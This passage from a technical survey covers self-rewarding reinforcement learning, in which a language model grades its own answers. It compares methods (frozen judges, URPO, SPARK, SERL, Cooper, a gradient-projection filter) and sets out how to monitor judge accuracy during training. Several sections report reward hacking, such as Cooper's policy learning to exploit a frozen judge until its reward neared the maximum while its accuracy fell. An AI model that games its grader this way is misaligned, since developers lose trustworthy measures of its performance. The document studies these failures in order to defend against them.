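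| The judge's weights from the policy's | Spillover | Exploitation of the judge's existing errors |

Africa and Ting use "decoupled" to mean that the grade is separate from the reward, as in their Honest condition. This removes the incentive to inflate grades because the model's judgments of its own work no longer determine its reward, so it doesn't help a developer who has no outside measure.

A developer can keep self-judging and still separate the weights, for example by using a frozen copy as the judge, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models for chemistry, also freezes its judge so that the policy doesn't have a moving target. Chen and Pan let their judge follow the policy for the first 250 steps and then locked its weights. This removed 89% of the effect of sharing, which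 they measured by how far the model's own scores diverged from those of outside judges.

Separate weights do not make the judge reliable. When Chen and Pan froze the judge from the start, the model's score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, still fell by 7.6 points, compared with 9.4 points when the weights were shared. Most of the drop on this test therefore did not require any change in the judge.

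Separating the context of a judgment is a different measure. In *SIGMA*, the model judges each criterion in a fresh call that contains the task and the response but not the reasoning behind the response. The judge cannot be swayed by that reasoning or by its verdicts on other criteria, but it is still the same model as the policy, so context separation alone does not prevent spillover.

Even a judge with its own weights and a fresh context can be too easily influenced by the answer it is grading. Zhou found that a judge accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers when its prompt told it to recompute the solution. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer, it accepted 1.2%.

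## Keeping the judging role accurate while the policy learns

Freezing the judge protects it from spillover but also stops it from learning during training. Developers who want the judge to improve with the policy have to let its weights change. They can steer that change by training the judging role on outside labels in the same run, or limit it by removing the part of each answer update that would alter the judge's verdicts.

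### Mixing outside labels into the run

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a single 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as both policy and judge on a mix of three kinds of data. For mathematics and programming problems, a program checks the answers. For open-ended instructions, the model samples eight responses, scores all eight in one pass, and receives those scores as its rewards. For preference data, which consists of sets of responses with a known ranking, the model acts only as a judge, and its reward depends on how well its scores reproduce the ranking.

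That reward is Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement between two rankings. If the model gives $N$ responses the scores $s_i$, and $g_i$ is higher for responses that should rank higher, then

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}\big[(s_i-s_j)(g_i-g_j)\big].$$

A pair counts +1 if the model's scores put it in the right order, −1 if they put it in the wrong order and 0 if they are equal, and $\tau$ is the average over all pairs. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C and the model scores them 8, 5 and 6. Two pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order, so the reward is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Uniform drift in the scores doesn't change this reward, just as it doesn't change group advantages.

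Lu and colleagues left out the open-ended instructions for the first 100 steps so that the judge could train on known rankings before its own scores were used.

They compared the shared model with a policy trained against a separate judge, which was trained on preference data and then frozen. The shared model scored higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 (44.84 against 42.24) and on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition (16.46 against 12.08). When they started from Qwen3-8B, the shared model again did better on AlpacaEval, but its mathematics average was slightly lower (39.57 against 39.75). An ordinary Llama 3.1 model collapsed under reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a version that had extra training on reasoning.

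None of this shows that a live judge was better than a frozen one. Unlike the other policy, the shared model also trained on preference data, and learning to compare answers may have improved the answers it wrote. A run with the same data and a frozen copy as the judge would separate the effect of the live judge from that of the preference data.

The effect of each kind of data is clearer. RewardBench tests how often a judge prefers the better of two responses. A dash marks a result that Lu and colleagues don't report.

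| Training data | AlpacaEval | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences and checkable problems | 31.43 | 85.15 |
| Preferences and open-ended instructions | 43.11 | 84.70 |
| All three | 44.84 | – |
| Checkable problems and open-ended instructions | – | 62.39 |
| Separate frozen judge | 42.24 | 83.55 |

The paper's headline figure of 85.15 comes from a model that never trained on its own scores. The second row is better evidence for self-judging, because that model did train on its own scores and still judged about as well as the separate judge.

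Without preference data, the judge scored only 62.39. Lu and colleagues call this catastrophic, but the untrained model had scored 57.22, so the judge was poor from the start and training improved it by only about five points. They conclude that a model starting without instruction training probably needs human preferences before it can judge itself reliably.

### Judging practice from checked answers

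RewardBench uses responses from other models, so it can't measure how well a judge assesses its own policy's answers. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang et al., 2025) builds its judging exercises from those answers. A program compares each final answer with the known solution to set the policy's reward. The checked answers then become exercises in which the model decides whether an answer is right, picks the better of two, or corrects a wrong one. The exercises need no further labelling, and they change as the policy does.

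Because the model's verdicts never set the policy's reward, SPARK isn't a self-rewarding system. For the same reason, its control runs give a clean view of spillover. The table shows average scores on judging tests:

| Training | Language model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 42.0 |
| Answers only | 44.4 | 50.0 |
| Judging only | 42.0 | 51.0 |
| SPARK | 57.3 | 54.1 |

Training on answers alone slightly lowered the language model Qwen2.5-7B's judging score but raised its vision-language counterpart's score by eight points. Developers can't assume that answer training will shift a new model's judging score in the same direction. Training on judging alone lowered the language model's score further, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

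SPARK also improved the vision-language model's precision and recall when it judged its own answers to problems from seven mathematics datasets. Poor self-judgment can make answers worse. When the untrained model checked its answers and revised those it judged to be wrong, its average accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.9%.

A self-rewarding system could use judging exercises on problems with known solutions, and the skill might carry over to open-ended questions. SPARK provides some evidence for this. All of its judging exercises were mathematical, yet the vision-language model's score on VL-RewardBench, which covers many kinds of visual questions, rose from 47.7 to 62.7.

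### DeepSeek's models as their own judges

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, supplied feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions, with several verdicts combined by vote. It scored 87.0 on RewardBench with single verdicts and 89.6 with six votes. Voting averages out random variation but doesn't correct an error the judge makes every time.

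The evidence for DeepSeek-V4 is weaker. PulseAugur's *DeepSeek-V4 trains with novel routing and reward methods*, a machine-written summary, describes the model as its own judge on complex tasks. Kili Technology, a data-labeling company, reports that a reward model that writes out its judgments replaced the older kind on hard-to-verify tasks, but that this approach still needs rubric-guided evaluation data.

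DeepSeek's own summaries don't confirm the self-judging. The abstract of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) mentions only a "comprehensive post-training pipeline". In a slightly longer description, DeepSeek says it trained separate specialists with supervised examples and reinforcement learning, then combined them by having one model learn from them. If the secondhand accounts are right, V4's judge had some outside guidance, as in URPO. It's unclear from these accounts whether the judge used the policy's latest weights or a saved copy, so V4 isn't yet evidence that a live judge is safe at this scale.

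### Rewarding a judge for agreeing with itself

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains the judging role without outside labels. The model writes four answers to each prompt and compares every pair four times, with the order swapped in half of the comparisons. An answer's reward is based on its share of wins. The judge's reward is +1 for a verdict that agrees with the overall ranking, −1 for one that disagrees and 0 if the two answers tie.

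The ranking comes from the same verdicts, so this reward measures consistency, not accuracy. A judge that always chose the longer answer would earn nearly the maximum reward. Because the ranking reflects most of the judge's verdicts on a certain kind of pair, training will make a judge that is right 70% of the time right more often, but it will also make one that is wrong 70% of the time wrong more often.

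Two of SERL's safeguards address such biases directly. The first ignores comparisons between answers whose lengths differ by more than about 20% and gives the longer answer less credit when it wins. Without this rule, the average summary grew past 1,000 tokens within a few steps, instead of staying around 600. The second swaps the order of the answers. Without it, the judge came to prefer whichever answer appeared second. The researchers knew to look for both biases, but a consistency reward could equally strengthen a bias nobody had thought of.

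SERL nevertheless raised Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 52.37% to 59.90%. Without the reward for consistent judging, the win rate reached only 54.50%, so consistency training seems to have made the judge's verdicts more useful as a reward. Ou and colleagues used outside models to evaluate the answers but not the verdicts, so the judge may have become more accurate or only less noisy. Training also lasted only a few dozen steps, which left little time for errors to build up.

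### Updating a separate judge

Outside labels also help when the two roles share no weights. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy alongside a separate 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The judge takes the question, a reference answer and the policy's solution as input. After scoring a batch, it trains on pairs of right and wrong solutions.

The right solutions are ones that a rule-based checker accepted. This checker misses many correct solutions in unusual formats, but 96% of those it accepts are correct. A language model produces the wrong solutions by rewriting correct ones to end in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the answers no longer match.

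Hong and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured average accuracy on five mathematics tests. Accuracy rose from 54.93% to 58.02% with the updated judge and fell to 38.91% with a frozen one. The frozen judge's average reward rose to nearly 1.0 during training, so the policy had evidently learned to exploit it. The updated judge's average reward stayed around 0.5.

Policy updates never changed the judge, so spillover can't explain any of this. The fresh labels helped by correcting the judge as the policy found weaknesses in it. But using the checker alone as the reward gave 57.48%, so most of the benefit didn't require a learned judge. Combining the checker with a learned judge would be more valuable on tasks where a program can check only some of the answers.

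### Filtering the answer update

Zhu and colleagues leave the judge untrained and restrict the answer updates instead. Their filter works as follows:

1. Before training, sample 16 questions from the training set and have the initial model answer each one. These pairs, called probes, need no labels.
2. At the start of each round, compute a verdict score for every probe. On the safety task, it is the log probability of "safe" minus that of "unsafe". Then compute its gradient $g_i$, which shows how each weight affects the verdict.
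3. Find the span of the 16 gradients, meaning every direction that a weighted sum of them can produce. Store it as a matrix $Q$, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1.
4. At each training step, let the optimizer propose a movement of the weights, $\Delta$. Remove a share $\alpha$ of the part that lies in the span, and apply the rest:

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta - \alpha\, QQ^{\top}\Delta.$$

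To first order, the proposed movement would change the verdict score of probe $i$ by $g_i\cdot\Delta$. Since $g_i$ lies in the span, only the part of $\Delta$ inside the span contributes to this change. Removing a share $\alpha$ of that part leaves

$$g_i\cdot\hat\Delta=(1-\alpha)\,g_i\cdot\Delta.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the filter halves the predicted change in every probe's verdict. It acts on the parameter update after Adam's rescaling, so the rescaling doesn't undermine it.

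The earlier two-answer example shows how a policy can keep learning under the filter. The policy uses the weights $u$ and $s$, and the judge uses $w$ and $s$. Let A be the only probe, with $c=1$, so that its verdict score is $w+s$. An ordinary step raises $u$ and $s$ by 0.0987 each. The part inside the span raises $w$ and $s$ by 0.0493 each, and the filter subtracts some or all of it:

| Share removed | Probability of A | Judge's score for A |
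|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.500 | 0.599 |
| $\alpha=0$ | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.543 | 0.610 |
| $\alpha=1$ | 0.537 | 0.599 |

With $\alpha=1$, the shared weight still rises, but $w$ falls by the same amount, which cancels the effect on the judge. The policy keeps about three quarters of its gain. In a language model, the same thing happens across billions of weights, and 16 probes can block at most 16 directions.

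### What the filter gains and costs

In ordinary training on the safety task, the filter made the largest difference for Llama-3.2-3B, which finished at 84.4% with it and 45.4% without it. Even the higher score was below the model's initial quality, so the developer would have done better not to train it this way. The three stronger models, which didn't need protection, lost 0.2 to 0.3 points.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a stress test in which they favored training questions where the judge disagreed most with GPT-5. They compared the filter with a frozen judge and with two controls. One control shrank every update to the size of a filtered one, and the other filtered out random directions. The table shows answer quality after three rounds, in percent:

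| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.9 | 86.6 |
| Smaller updates | 79.4 | 67.3 |
| Random directions | 79.9 | 66.2 |
| Frozen judge | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| Filter | 85.2 | 81.7 |

Without protection, Llama-3.1-8B's judging accuracy fell to 74.5%. The filter prevented a loss of 10.7 points, and smaller updates alone prevented a loss of 4.9, so almost half of the filter's benefit on this model may come from making updates smaller. The choice of directions seems to account for the rest.

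The filter beat the frozen judge on Qwen. It was already ahead after the first round, when both methods still used the same initial judge and quality with the frozen judge had dropped to 79.1%. The filter must therefore have reduced the harm that bad labels did directly to the policy, rather than protecting the judge better. On Llama, the frozen judge did better. These figures are single point estimates, so they don't establish a general ranking. Every method left both models worse than before training.

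Removing more of the update, by raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1, gained only 0.3 points under stress and lost 1.4 points in ordinary training. Adding probes helped more at first. Quality under stress rose from 81.1% with 8 probes to 85.2% with 16, but only to 86.5% with 128. With 16 probes, a round took 2.4% longer and needed about 4 GB more GPU memory.

### What the filter misses

The filter is accurate only for small weight changes, because it uses gradients from the start of the round, which go out of date as the weights move. Updating the gradients more often would help but would take more compute.

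The filter protects verdicts on answers outside the probe set only to the extent that their gradients overlap with those of the probes. Zhu and colleagues tested this by keeping the safety probes while training Llama-3.1-8B on other subjects under the same kind of stress. The filter had raised quality by 10.7 points on the safety task, but it added only 2.8 on general knowledge and 3.2 on reasoning. A model that trains on many kinds of question probably needs probes from each. Replacing the probes' answers with newer ones made almost no difference, though the test lasted only three rounds.

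The filter uses no labels and resists helpful changes as much as harmful ones, so the judge keeps its original errors, as a frozen judge would. Judging examples with outside labels could correct these errors. A developer could filter only the updates from answer training and leave those from the labeled examples unfiltered, so that the judge would change mainly where there was evidence that it should. None of these experiments tried the combination. The labeled examples would also change how the model answers, so the developer would need to monitor the policy too.

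### Checking the judge during training

Whichever method developers choose, they need to measure the judge's accuracy throughout training. Two checks catch different failures, and both require labels that are never used in training.

The first uses a fixed set of good and bad answers, several for each question. The developer labels them before training, saves the initial judge's scores, and has every checkpoint score them again under the same prompt. Scoring the set twice with the initial judge shows how much the scores vary by chance. The developer should report approval rates for good and bad answers separately, along with how often the judge ranks a good answer above a bad one.

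A judge can pass this check and still misjudge the answers the policy now produces. Cooper's frozen judge scored 89.42% on a fixed test, and would have scored the same at every checkpoint because its weights never changed. But it gave the policy nearly full reward, even though the final policy solved only 29.7% of the problems on one standard mathematics test. The policy had moved to answers that the fixed test didn't contain. In Zhou's comparisons, frozen judges were also too lenient towards a trained policy's wrong answers.

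For the second check, the developer therefore samples new answers from the current policy at each checkpoint, has people or a stronger model label some of them, and compares the labels with the judge's verdicts. This estimates self-reward fidelity. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, full evaluation gave a fidelity of 91.1% for ordinary training of Llama-3.1-8B and 74.4% for the stress test. With only 32 labels, the estimates averaged 90.5% and 73.3%, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.3 points, which is precise enough to notice a collapse. With 256 labels, the standard deviations fell to 1.1 and 1.7 points, but a drop of two or three points could still be chance.

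The labeled sample should be random, because a sample of only uncertain cases would make the judge look worse than it is. Developers could still use the judge's uncertainty to decide where extra labels would be most useful. Zhu and colleagues found that they could select harmful training questions without labels by choosing those where the judge was least certain.

No single level of fidelity is safe for every model and task. On general knowledge, Qwen-3-4B kept a fidelity of 87.7% under stress while its answers became slightly worse than before training. The developer should therefore also track answer quality, and count wrong approvals separately from wrong rejections. In a six-round run with misleading text added to the questions, Llama-3.1-8B ended with an answer quality of 25.6% and a fidelity of 27.8%, so the judge must have approved most of the unsafe answers.

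The judge's scores can also be skewed by *self-attribution bias*, a tendency to rate an action more favorably when it appears as the model's own earlier turn in a conversation than when it appears in a new prompt. A fixed test set pasted into new prompts can't reveal this bias. If the judge grades answers within the conversation that produced them, the check on fresh answers should do the same. Scoring a sample both ways would show how much the setting changes the scores, and grading every answer in a new prompt should reduce the bias.

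Together, the two checks help to locate a fault:

| Accuracy on fixed answers | Accuracy on fresh answers | Likely explanation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No sign of a failing judge | Continue training |
| Falling | Falling | The judge has become worse | Restore an earlier judge, filter updates or add judging labels |
| Steady | Falling | The policy now writes answers that the judge misreads | Label some of those answers and train the judge on them |
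| Falling | Steady | The judge has become worse on answers that the policy seldom writes | Watch for their return |

In the third case, restoring the original judge may not help, because it could misread the new answers just as badly.

Developers should never select checkpoints by self-score alone. In *Cooper*, the frozen judge's reward approached its maximum around the time the policy's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 58% to below 52%. The checkpoint with the highest reward would have been a policy that had learned to fool its judge. Outside labels on fresh answers are a better basis for the choice. Developers should also hold back a second labeled set for the final evaluation, since repeated selection on one set favors checkpoints that happen to do well on it. A sudden rise in the self-score can still be a warning sign, and developers should respond by labeling more answers before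 training continues.
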